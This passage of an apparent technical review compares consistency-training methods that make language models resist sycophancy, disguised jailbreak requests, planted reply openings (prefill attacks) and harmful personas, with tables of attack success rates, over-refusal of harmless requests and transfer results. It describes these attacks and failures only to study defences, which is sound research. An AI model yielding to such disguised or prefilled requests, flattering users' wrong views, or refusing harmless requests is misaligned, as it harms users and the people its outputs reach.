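| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

BCT stopped more unsafe requests than ACT on every model. On Gemini, it reduced the share of unsafe requests that succeeded from 57.5% to 5.7%, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. With ACT, 38.1% of unsafe requests succeeded and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless ones. Training on both losses gave nearly the same results as BCT alone, with 6.6% of unsafe requests succeeding and 75.7% of harmless ones answered. Because there were few harmless requests, the 95% interval for ACT's 88.3% runs from 82% to 94%, and the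 apparent increase in refusals may be due to chance. The harmless requests were also designed to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

Part of BCT's loss of helpfulness comes from how the researchers chose the final model. Other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less, while ACT did little to reduce unsafe compliance under any setting. After fine-tuning on refusals written by the previous-generation Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model complied with 12.6% of unsafe requests and answered 85.1% of harmless ones, arguably a better balance than BCT's. Training on the model's own fresh responses had a clear advantage against sycophancy but not here, perhaps because Gemini 2.0 Flash was a much better source of training responses than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

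The two methods also produced different refusals. After BCT, Gemini's refusals tended to use a few standard phrases. After ACT, they included more explanation, and sometimes stayed in the requested role while withholding the dangerous content. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT narrows the responses because it trains on specific wording, whereas ACT constrains only how the model processes the prompt. They also speculate that ACT produces a detector of unsafe requests that rarely flags harmless ones but misses many disguised ones.

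Both methods depend on good behaviour on the clean prompt, and a developer should check more than the behaviour in training. Africa and Mani tested their deliberately faulty models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with responses scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of those runs used methods other than ACT and BCT, so the result is a reason to run such a test but doesn't measure the effect of either method.

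### Whether similar answers need similar activations

Irpan and colleagues tracked the activation distance and the BCT loss while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Under BCT, the activation distance rose while the answers improved. Under ACT, the distance stayed small, but the BCT loss barely fell. In an earlier patching experiment, they had corrected many answers by copying clean activations into a wrapped run. The BCT result shows that a model can also reach better answers without moving towards those activations.

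A toy example makes this less surprising. Suppose a hidden state is two numbers (a, b), and the model answers correctly whenever a is positive, regardless of b.

| State | Value | Distance from clean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | (2, 0) | 0 | Right |
| Wrapped prompt, untrained | (−1, 1) | 3.2 | Wrong |
| Wrapped prompt, after output matching | (2, 5) | 5.0 | Right |
| Wrapped prompt, after partial alignment | (−0.1, 0.3) | 2.1 | Wrong |

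Output matching does not constrain b, so the distance between the activations with and without the misleading cue can grow even as the answer becomes correct. Partial alignment removes a third of that distance but leaves the activation on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the answer is still wrong. Perfect alignment would correct the answer, but training never reaches it, and the distance alone doesn't show whether the remaining gap matters.

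*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a class of neural networks, two models can have very different representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities is small. Closeness under another, specially designed distance between the probabilities does imply similar representations, up to a linear transformation. The theorem compares two models on the same inputs, rather than one model on a clean and a wrapped prompt, so it supports the general point only by analogy.

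ACT's loss compares the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the original model's activations on the clean prompt. If Irpan and colleagues plotted this loss for Gemma, some of its rise under BCT may come from weight changes that shifted the activations for both prompts in the same way. Comparing the trained model's own activations on the two prompts would separate this shift from a real difference between them.

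Much of ACT's effect may not have shown up in the BCT loss, because that loss is averaged over every token in the response. If a response has 100 tokens and only one states the answer, raising the probability of the right letter from 30% to 90% lowers that token's loss from 1.20 to 0.11 but lowers the average by only 0.011. ACT could therefore change many answers while its BCT loss curve stays almost flat.

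Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model, adding MLPCT and AttCT. BCT again reduced mainly its own loss, and the activation methods reduced the BCT loss comparatively little.

### Cues before a shared question

Gautam and colleagues also tested all four methods against sycophancy in five open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, training with one pass through 4,000 prompts. The first two rows below show the biased reasoning rate after training as a fraction of its original value, averaged over the models. The last row shows how often the models agreed with a user's stated views on an Anthropic test covering politics, philosophy and research, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

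| Test | Untrained | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers on MMLU | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Held-out questions | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Anthropic opinions test | 90% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 79% |

The three activation methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer and barely changed accuracy on clean MMLU questions. They had little effect on the opinions test, and BCT's 79% there depends on one model, Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92% to 46%. Gautam and colleagues also trained three of the models with the two best methods, either alternating them or running one after the other, but the combinations rarely beat the better method alone.

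BCT's poor result conflicts with the earlier studies. On Gemma 3 4B, the biased reasoning rate was 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after it, whereas Irpan and colleagues found BCT as good as ACT on that model. Weak training is a likely cause. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method separately. Gautam and colleagues ran their tuning experiments for MLPCT and AttCT at a learning rate of 0.000003. If they used the same rate for BCT, it was more than 30 times lower than the lowest rate that Imran and colleagues used to train adapters with BCT. The table is therefore good evidence that activation matching works here, but weak evidence that it beats output matching.

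On disguised unsafe requests, only AttCT clearly helped. Averaged over the five models, it cut the attack success rate from 35% to 27% on one collection and from 23% to 16% on another, but did not improve it on a third. It also made the most cautious model, Qwen3 4B, much less safe, raising its attack success rates from 2–6% to 22–27%. That model had only 65 training prompts after filtering because it seldom complied with any request. The paper gives ACT results for this test in one table but notes under another that ACT was not run, so those results are unusable.

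### When affected tokens have no clean counterpart

Activation matching failed in two of the other settings that Gautam and colleagues tried, and the reason follows from the order of the tokens:

1. A loss that compares hidden states needs a token that occurs in both prompts, and its two hidden states must differ.
2. When an opinion comes before a question, every token of the question meets both conditions.
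3. When the interfering text comes after the prompt, the prompt's hidden states are identical in both versions. The loss on them starts at zero, and so does its gradient.
4. The tokens that the interfering text does affect are its own words and the response that follows. The clean prompt contains neither, so there is no clean vector to move them towards.

| Interfering text | Tokens in both versions | Do their hidden states differ? |
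|---|---|---|
| Opinion before a question | The question | Yes |
| Planted opening of the model's reply | The whole prompt | No |
| Earlier answers and the user's rejections | The opening question | No |

BCT avoids this difficulty because its target is a response. The model can generate that response from the clean prompt and then be trained to give it after any interfering text.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much the planted opening, the prefill attack described earlier, raised the rate of compliance with 50 harmful requests. The increase was 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B before BCT, and zero for both afterward. They adapted BCT for this test by taking the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the clean prompt, then training it to give those probabilities after each word of the planted opening, so that it could still begin a refusal.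 They also added a small loss on ordinary refusals. A control with that loss alone would show how much it contributed.

After AttCT, the increases were 46 and 36 points, close to the untrained values. ACT left Llama's increase at 50 points but raised Gemma's to 80. It also reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. A loss that provides no training signal should leave a model unchanged, so something else in those runs must have changed the weights. MLPCT alone damaged the models, and adding BCT to it brought the increase to zero, as BCT alone had.

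The other failure was expressing distress after repeated rejection. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a task and replied to each of its first 20 answers with a neutral message that the answer was wrong. A judge model scored each answer for expressions of distress from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as high. The tasks were 25 everyday requests and 15 puzzles, with five conversations per task.

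| Measure | Untrained | Instruction training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress at turn 20, everyday requests | 62% | 78% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| High distress at turn 20, puzzles | 89% | 47% | 0% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Average score over all turns, puzzles | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The activation methods made the model's answers to everyday requests more distressed and raised the average score on the puzzles. Most of the tokens these methods compared had no clean counterpart, so many sets of activations could lower the loss equally well, whether or not they produced calm answers. Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general, since training on ordinary instructions also raised the rate on everyday requests from 62% to 78%.

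BCT's targets were the model's own responses to the opening question, some of which another model had rewritten to fit the tone of the conversation. The BCT experiment is therefore partly a test of training on calm responses, as well as of consistency.

An activation loss could in principle cover the response too. It would compare the model's hidden states at each token of the same saved response, placed once after the clean prompt and once after the wrapped prompt. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* does this for summaries of perturbed articles. Irpan and colleagues left the response out of ACT to avoid training on text that might become outdated, and none of the three activation methods in these experiments used the response.

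### Cases where the position is right but the result is mixed

Activation matching needs a shared question after the cue, but having one doesn't guarantee a good result, as the persona test of Gautam and colleagues shows. The test places biographical facts about a persona before the question. The training pairs used facts about Hitler, and the test covered 24 harmful and 20 harmless personas. The figures are for a 27-billion-weight Gemma model given the largest number of facts. A judge scored how well the answers fitted human values, with 100 as the best score.

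| Measure | Untrained | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a harmful persona | 93% | 39% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Values score, harmful personas | 11 | 69 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Values score, harmless personas | 90 | 96 | 98 | 60 | 100 |

BCT's results look perfect, but the four test questions were also in the pool of 19 used to make the training pairs, so BCT could learn its standard answers to exactly those questions. MLPCT scored 60 on each of the 20 harmless personas, which suggests the model gave much the same answers regardless of the persona. ACT and AttCT had a weaker effect but kept the model's good behaviour with harmless figures such as Marie Curie.

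In the last setting, researchers tested BCT but none of the activation methods. Developers who must fine-tune on data containing a harmful trait can add a system prompt during training, an instruction placed before the conversation that describes the trait. The model then tends to show the trait only when the prompt is present. In three open models trained this way on harmful sports advice, 29–40% of responses were misaligned when the prompt was restored. Gautam and colleagues then trained each model to give the same responses with the prompt as it had given without it. Training on fewer than 200 such pairs removed 96–100% of the misalignment, while a control with the same amount of ordinary instruction training reduced it only partly. Because the system prompt comes before the user's question, activations on the question would have clean counterparts to match, so it would be worth comparing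 activation matching with BCT here.

In a blog post on the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues use these results to recommend activation methods when every affected token has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the failure develops over the response or the conversation. This rule of thumb fits the prefill and rejection results well and the persona results less well. The comparison by Irpan and colleagues goes against it, since BCT was far better than ACT on disguised requests, even though most of them had a shared ending whose activations ACT could match.

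### Correction directions inside the model

Because ACT, MLPCT and AttCT have different losses, they could have reduced sycophancy in three different ways. To test this, Gautam and colleagues ran 300 MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion through the untrained Gemma 3 4B and a version trained with each method. For each method, they subtracted the untrained model's activation at the last prompt token from the trained model's and averaged the differences over the questions to get a vector, the method's correction direction.

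The three activation methods had similar directions, with the cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 at layer 13 reported above. Random vectors of the same length had similarities near zero, as expected for vectors with 2,560 entries. BCT's direction was unrelated to the other three at layer 13 and partly opposed to them in deeper layers, with similarities of −0.22 to −0.45 at layer 28. Adding any of the three activation methods' directions to the untrained model also shifted later layers in much the same way, but adding BCT's direction did not produce a similar shift.

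BCT's direction may differ from the others because its training run was ineffective. In the sycophancy results, BCT barely changed how biased Gemma 3 4B was, so if the analysis used that model, it compared three corrections that worked with one that didn't. Repeating the analysis on a BCT model as robust as the one Irpan and colleagues trained would show whether the two kinds of loss lead to different solutions.

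Gautam and colleagues also tested where the correction acts. They added each method's direction at one layer, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream a few layers later. The effect on the answer disappeared for all four methods, so they conclude that the residual stream carries the correction. This was almost certain in advance, because layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream.

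The patching experiment described earlier is more informative. Copying one activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the untrained one recovered 78% of the accuracy gain, while patches from the BCT model had little effect. The experiment used only questions that the ACT model answered correctly and the untrained model didn't, so the 78% doesn't cover questions that ACT failed to correct. The copied activation also comes from the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its answer. By layer 26, that activation may already contain the choice of answer, in which case the patch copies the choice without showing how ACT changed the processing that led to it.

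## Transfer to new tasks, new perturbations and new models

A developer can't train on every input that users will send, so the value of alignment depends on how far its effect extends beyond the training pairs. Transfer can mean four things, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore typos in film reviews.

| Transfer to | What it would require in this example |
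|---|---|
| New tasks | The model also ignores typos in legal questions |
| New perturbations of the same kind | The model ignores misspellings that its training data did not contain |
| Another kind of failure | The model also resists a user's mistaken opinion |
| Another model | The same training works on a second model, or the second model can use the first one's trained weights |

Agrawal and colleagues tested on three tasks that were absent from their training data, and Sun and colleagues tested on unseen phrasings. The method tested on the widest range of tasks trains a model to respond consistently to several phrasings of a question.

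### Learning from a model's own agreement

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation, which needs several phrasings of each question but no correct answers. The method picks two phrasings at random and trains the model to give the same answer probabilities under one as it gave under the other. Any phrasing can be the target, and *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pulls the probabilities for every phrasing towards the average across all of them, so the model can get worse on phrasings it handled well.

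Swarm distillation can also collapse into giving the same answer to every question. Zhou and colleagues limit this risk with a very small LoRA adapter (rank 1) and keep the version of the model from just before Fleiss' kappa starts to fall steadily. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of phrasings that get the same answer. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the answer to each phrasing were drawn at random from the model's overall answer frequencies. If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time, Pₑ is 0.905, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. A model that uses two answers equally often and gives the same answer to both phrasings in 80% of pairs has a kappa of 0.60.

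Flip-Flop Consistency replaces the average over all phrasings with a majority vote. For each unlabelled question, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on every phrasing and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. Find the answer that more than half of the phrasings produce. If there is none, skip the question.
3. Train the model to give the majority answer under every phrasing.
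4. Rank the phrasings that voted with the majority by confidence, which is the log-probability of the majority answer minus that of the best alternative. Put the top few in a confident group.
5. Average the output probabilities of the confident group, and pull every other phrasing towards that average. Pull the members of the confident group towards one another as well.

The loss for one question is:

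loss = λ × CE(majority answer) + w × average of KL(q_s ‖ q̄) + β × JSD(confident group)

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × σ(Δ/t)

q_s is the output distribution under a phrasing outside the confident group, and q̄ is the confident group's average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ and β are fixed weights. Δ is the gap between the two groups in their average log-likelihood for the majority answer, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. For RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Hejabi and colleagues set w_min to 0.05, w_max to 0.35 and t to 2.2. A gap of zero gives w = 0.20 and a gap of 2.2 gives w = 0.27, so a larger gap produces a stronger pull. If all the phrasings agree confidently, the method drops this pull.

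### How much the alignment step adds

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 English classification datasets with 4 to 15 phrasings each. The figures below are averages over the datasets for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, calculated from the published results. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's predictions of a label that are correct with the share of that label's cases it finds. The spread is the standard deviation of F1 across phrasings.

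| Training | F1 | Spread | Agreement between phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 10.0 | 66.9% |
| Swarm distillation | 48.9 | 9.6 | 66.5% |
| Majority vote alone (steps 1–3) | 55.9 | 7.0 | 78.5% |
| Full method | 56.5 | 6.7 | 78.5% |

The vote alone raised F1 by 8.36 points, and the full method raised it by 8.94, so pulling the phrasings together added about 0.6 points and did not improve agreement. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, so the 0.6-point gain is uncertain. As in the studies of training on perturbed examples, most of the benefit came from training on varied phrasings with a shared answer.

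The loss uses no correct answers, but the team chose the settings for each dataset by hand and picked the final model by its F1 on labelled validation data. The method also depends on the majority answer being right. A majority existed for 93.9% of validation questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the majority answers had an F1 of only 1.2, and training lowered the model's F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

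Swarm distillation had looked much better in its original tests. On the 3-billion-weight T0, a model trained on many tasks, it raised accuracy on 9 of the same 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. However, Zhou and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over all phrasings, whereas Hejabi and colleagues score each phrasing separately. Zhou and colleagues also included a control in which each phrasing learned only from its own predictions. On HellaSwag, the control raised accuracy from 27.8% to 32.5% and swarm distillation to 34.2%, so most of the gain there didn't depend on agreement between phrasings. On RTE, the control barely changed accuracy, while swarm distillation raised it from 64.6% to 75.2%.

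Hejabi and colleagues call step 5 representation alignment, but it compares probabilities for the answer's tokens, which makes it a form of output matching. To measure its effect on hidden states, they compared those in the last layer just before the answer under different phrasings. The average cosine similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets and by 0.040 overall, with WinoGrande alone accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Similarity and answer agreement also did not rise proportionally. On ANLI R3, another set of inference questions, agreement rose by 16 points while similarity rose by only 0.003.

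Greater similarity could also be a sign of collapse, so the team checked the four inference datasets whose labels mean the same thing in every question. Questions with the same correct answer moved closer together, while those with different answers stayed the same distance apart or moved slightly further apart.

### New tasks

To test transfer, Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on each of eight datasets and tested each trained model on the other ten, giving 80 pairs. Compared with the untrained model, F1 rose in 74 pairs, agreement rose in 64, and the spread across phrasings fell in 66. The average changes were +7.6 points of F1, +7.5 points of agreement and −2.9 points of spread. When the models were tested on the dataset they had trained on, the average changes over the same eight datasets were larger, at +12.5, +15.2 and −4.4 points.

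A large gain on one dataset did not always carry over to others. Training on HellaSwag raised the model's F1 on that dataset from 35.4 to 70.3, but raised F1 on the other datasets by only 2.8 points on average. Training on COPA, which has just 300 training questions about causes and effects, produced the largest average gain on other datasets, 11.8 points.

These results probably overstate transfer between tasks. The team left out three datasets as training sources because the method had worked poorly on them, and in 23 of the 80 pairs both datasets are of the same type, such as two sets of inference questions. The tests also compare the method with the untrained model, but not with the majority vote alone or ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether step 5 helps on new tasks.

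Zhou and colleagues ran a narrower test of transfer, between datasets for the same task. They trained T0 on unlabelled inference questions from MNLI and tested it on RTE, where it scored 75.5%, compared with 75.2% after training on RTE's own questions. Training on QNLI, whose questions differ more from RTE's, gave 72.9%. These figures show only that the method doesn't need text from the dataset it will be tested on.

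*Prompt-Robust Language Models* uses stronger controls and reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on 48 datasets. They tested on the same 11 datasets as the two studies above, and none of the tasks in these datasets appeared in training. They evaluated Contrastive Instruction Tuning, which aligns hidden states, and a method that matches output probabilities. The controls were trained on many phrasings with only the ordinary loss.

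Neither extra loss reliably beat the simplest control, which used one phrasing per training batch. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's text and the correct answer. Compared with training on a single phrasing, the control raised the score under the worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. The contrastive loss had the best average score only on Qwen3 8B. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasing remained 40–57% of performance.

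The researchers also checked whether each loss had changed what it was meant to change. The contrastive loss compares hidden states at the answer tokens, where it made phrasings of the same question more similar to one another than to other inputs by 0.74–0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the last token of the prompt, before any answer, its advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best controls on the Llama models. The output-matching loss gave the Llama models the most consistent probabilities on validation questions from the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

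In use, a model has to choose its answer from the prompt alone, so making hidden states similar at the answer tokens may come too late to help. ACT and the method of Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing hidden states on the prompt. They also use a fixed reference, unlike both methods in this comparison. The researchers copied the contrastive method's settings from its original paper without tuning them, which may have hurt its performance. The result therefore weakens the case for adding an extra loss when training on varied, labelled data, but it doesn't settle whether alignment to a fixed reference transfers to new tasks.

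### New phrasings and tool descriptions

Hejabi and colleagues also withheld some phrasings from training. For RTE, they trained on five phrasings and tested on the other five. For the three ANLI datasets, they trained on five or ten phrasings and tested on five others. F1 and agreement on the unseen phrasings generally rose with the number of training phrasings, though ANLI R3 dipped slightly at ten. All the phrasings come from one public collection, so the test covers new wording in a familiar style, but not typos or deliberate attacks.

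Training on one kind of perturbation can help with another. Yan and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, but their contrastive loss also cut the relative damage from character edits by about half. Similarly, Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train models to ignore a system prompt that triggered harmful sports advice. Reworded and indirect versions of that prompt then produced misaligned responses at most 3% of the time.

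Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, offer the clearest evidence that a consistency term can add something to varied data. They study agents, models that call external tools such as a weather service. Changing the name of a tool also changes the correct output, since the agent must use the new name. Matching the agent's text word for word would therefore be wrong, and the method compares the probabilities of choosing equivalent tools instead:

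1. Replace every tool name with a neutral one, such as "function_01", and keep the descriptions.
2. Make a second version with new neutral names and a different order, and add a worse duplicate of each tool, such as one whose description says that it is slower.
3. Train the agent to choose equivalent tools with the same probabilities in both versions. A stop-gradient holds the first version's probabilities constant.

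The team trained Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3.5 4B on 3,920 examples, using an ordinary task reward in addition to the consistency term, then tested them on kinds of change absent from training. These changes cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent by nearly 25%, and the new method recovered 10.5%. In all three groups of unseen changes, it also beat a control trained on the same altered tool lists without the consistency term. Accuracy on the original tools held steady. Like Flip-Flop Consistency, the method works on outputs, so these results don't show whether aligning hidden states would transfer as well.

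### Another kind of failure

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training against one failure protects a model against others. They tested three adapters for Gemma 3 27B, each trained against a single failure, on four failures. Only the sycophancy adapter was trained with an activation method (MLPCT); the other two were trained with BCT. The figures are as published, and lower is better in every column.

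| Trained against | Sycophancy, relative to untrained | Success rate of unsafe requests | Frustration score on puzzles | Extra compliance after a planted reply opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Disguised unsafe requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The activation adapter cut the effect of planted reply openings from 0.52 to 0.34, left unsafe requests almost unchanged, and made frustration worse. The improvement on planted openings is uncertain because the baseline in the paper's separate experiment on them was 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 27B. The two experiments used different sets of prompts, so both baselines could be right. But if the true baseline in the table were 0.36, the adapter would have had almost no effect on planted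 openings.

A larger doubt concerns the 0.87 in the last row, reported earlier as the jailbreak success rate for the model trained to stay calm. The paper's appendix reports the same change, from 0.49 to 0.87, as a rise in the share of harmful requests that the model refused. An error in the table seems more likely than one in the appendix, which compares six versions of the model and discusses the rise as an improvement. If so, the paper's main example of harmful transfer would be an example of helpful transfer.

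Gautam and colleagues propose that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. The table fits this rule poorly, even apart from the disputed figure:

- Sycophancy and disguised unsafe requests both call for ignoring misleading text around a request. The sycophancy adapter nevertheless left the success rate of unsafe requests at 0.47.
- Resisting a user's wrong suggestion and staying calm when a user wrongly rejects an answer both call for not giving way to the user. The sycophancy adapter nevertheless raised the frustration score.
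- The adapter trained on disguised unsafe requests did not reduce their success rate, which went from 0.49 to 0.51. It still cut the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81, so the improvement can't come from a correction that worked on the original failure.

Part of the transfer probably comes from fine-tuning in general. In the appendix, training on ordinary instructions raised the refusal rate from 0.49 to 0.65, about 40% of the frustration adapter's gain. It also improved the model's resistance to wrong suggestions in multiple-choice questions more than that adapter did, partly because the model gave fewer answers that the scoring program couldn't interpret.

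Training against frustration with the activation methods ACT, AttCT and MLPCT lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 49% to 34–39%. These methods also failed to reduce frustration, so the result shows how a badly chosen target can affect other behaviour, not how a successful correction transfers.

Moving the same text within a prompt can reverse an adapter's effect. The frustration adapter trained with BCT raised the model's average score for human values from 52.6 to 62.5 when facts about a harmful figure came before the question. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, although the desired correction was the same. The three activation methods stayed within about three points of the untrained model in that case. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the adapter had taught the model to cooperate when a user seems to ask for role-play.

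### Repeating the training on another model

Researchers have repeated alignment training on several model families, and its success depends on both the failure it targets and the model. For each of the five models Gautam and colleagues tested, the table shows the biased reasoning rate on MMLU before and after ACT, and the success rate of unsafe requests from one collection before and after AttCT.

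| Model | Biased reasoning, ACT | Unsafe requests, AttCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 → 0.001 | 51% → 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.451 → −0.008 | 49% → 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 → 0.019 | 35% → 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 → −0.002 | 6% → 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.198 → 0.011 | 36% → 30% |

ACT removed nearly all the effect of a suggested answer in every model. AttCT halved the success rate of unsafe requests in the two Gemma models but made Qwen3 4B much less safe. The small drops in Llama and Qwen3 8B could be noise, since there were only 100 requests per model. The average success rate over the five models fell from 35% to 27%, but this average isn't representative of any model family.

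Some of this variance probably comes from the training data, since filtering left 164 to 175 requests for the Gemma models but only 65 for Qwen3 4B. Results can also differ within a model family. Irpan and colleagues found that ACT reduced the success of disguised requests by 39 points on Gemma 2 27B and by 12 on Gemma 3 4B.

Flip-Flop Consistency raised average F1 by 8.9 points on Qwen2.5 3B and by 8.0 on Llama 3.2 3B, but the gains came from different datasets.

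| Dataset | Change in F1, Qwen2.5 3B | Change in F1, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +34.9 | +15.5 |
| ANLI R1 | +19.2 | +4.1 |
| StoryCloze | +11.0 | +29.2 |
| WSC | −0.7 | +9.8 |
| RTE | +3.7 | −0.6 |
| WiC | −1.5 | −5.6 |

Room for improvement explains some of the differences. On StoryCloze, for instance, Qwen started at 85 and Llama at 65. It does not explain the difference on WSC, where the two models started within three points of each other. Hejabi and colleagues tested only Qwen on new tasks and unseen phrasings, so the 80 pairs provide no evidence about Llama.

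Larger models sometimes benefit more than smaller ones. When Zhou and colleagues applied swarm distillation to the test questions, accuracy on RTE rose by 10.6 points in the 3-billion-weight T0 and by 2.8 in the 11-billion-weight version. On HellaSwag, the smaller model gained 5.9 points and the larger one 10.6. On WSC, the smaller model lost 11.5 points because the kappa rule picked a bad stopping point, while the larger one gained 1.9. The larger model's results come from a single run.

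Training on varied phrasings is simpler than adding an alignment loss, but it doesn't help every model. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, training on all the phrasings shuffled together lowered the score under the worst phrasing from 0.519 to 0.458 for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it for the other three models.

### Reusing the trained weights

Copying a trained adapter into another model, instead of repeating the training, rarely works directly. A LoRA adapter's matrices must fit the sizes of the weight matrices it modifies, and even two models of equal size can encode the same information in different directions.

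Several methods transfer an adapter from one language model to another. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this without the adapter's training data. It finds the main directions in the weights of both models, computes a linear map between the two sets, and uses the map to project the adapter's changes into the new model. According to *GRAFT* (2026), Trans-LoRA trains a new adapter to imitate the old one on synthetic examples, and LoRA-X works only for adapters that were constrained during their original training.

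Moving an adapter between closely related models is easier. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) moved adapters from one version of TinyLlama, a small language model, to another. On a text-generation task and a summarisation task, their scores differed only slightly from those of adapters trained directly on the second version.

An alternative is to move the correction itself. The researchers behind *PRISM* (2026) use a direction in one model's activations to change how it calls tools, and transfer that direction to a larger model in the same family. They run both models on the same harmless inputs and record the activations x_small and x_large. After reducing these to their main components, they fit a linear map:

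x_large ≈ W x_small + b

The matrix W converts a direction in the smaller model into one in the larger model. The same procedure could in principle transfer the correction directions that Gautam and colleagues measured for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT.

There appears to be no published test of moving a robustness-trained adapter, or such a correction direction, to a second model. The transfer could fail even though ordinary adapters have been moved successfully. A clean prompt and its misspelt version usually have similar representations, and Wu and Khosla found that models agree much less about nearby sentences than about the broad arrangement of all sentences. The correlation between two models' sentence distances was about 0.53 over all pairs but only 0.10 among the closest neighbours. A map between models that fits the broad arrangement could therefore miss the small differences that alignment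 has to correct.

The pairs of clean and perturbed text are much easier to reuse than the weights. Agrawal and colleagues trained both Llama 3 and Flan-T5 on AdvMix, and each model supplied its own references. A developer who replaces a model can keep the texts, recompute the clean hidden states and train a new adapter. The developer does need to refilter any pairs chosen for a particular model's failures, such as the disguised unsafe requests, for the new model.
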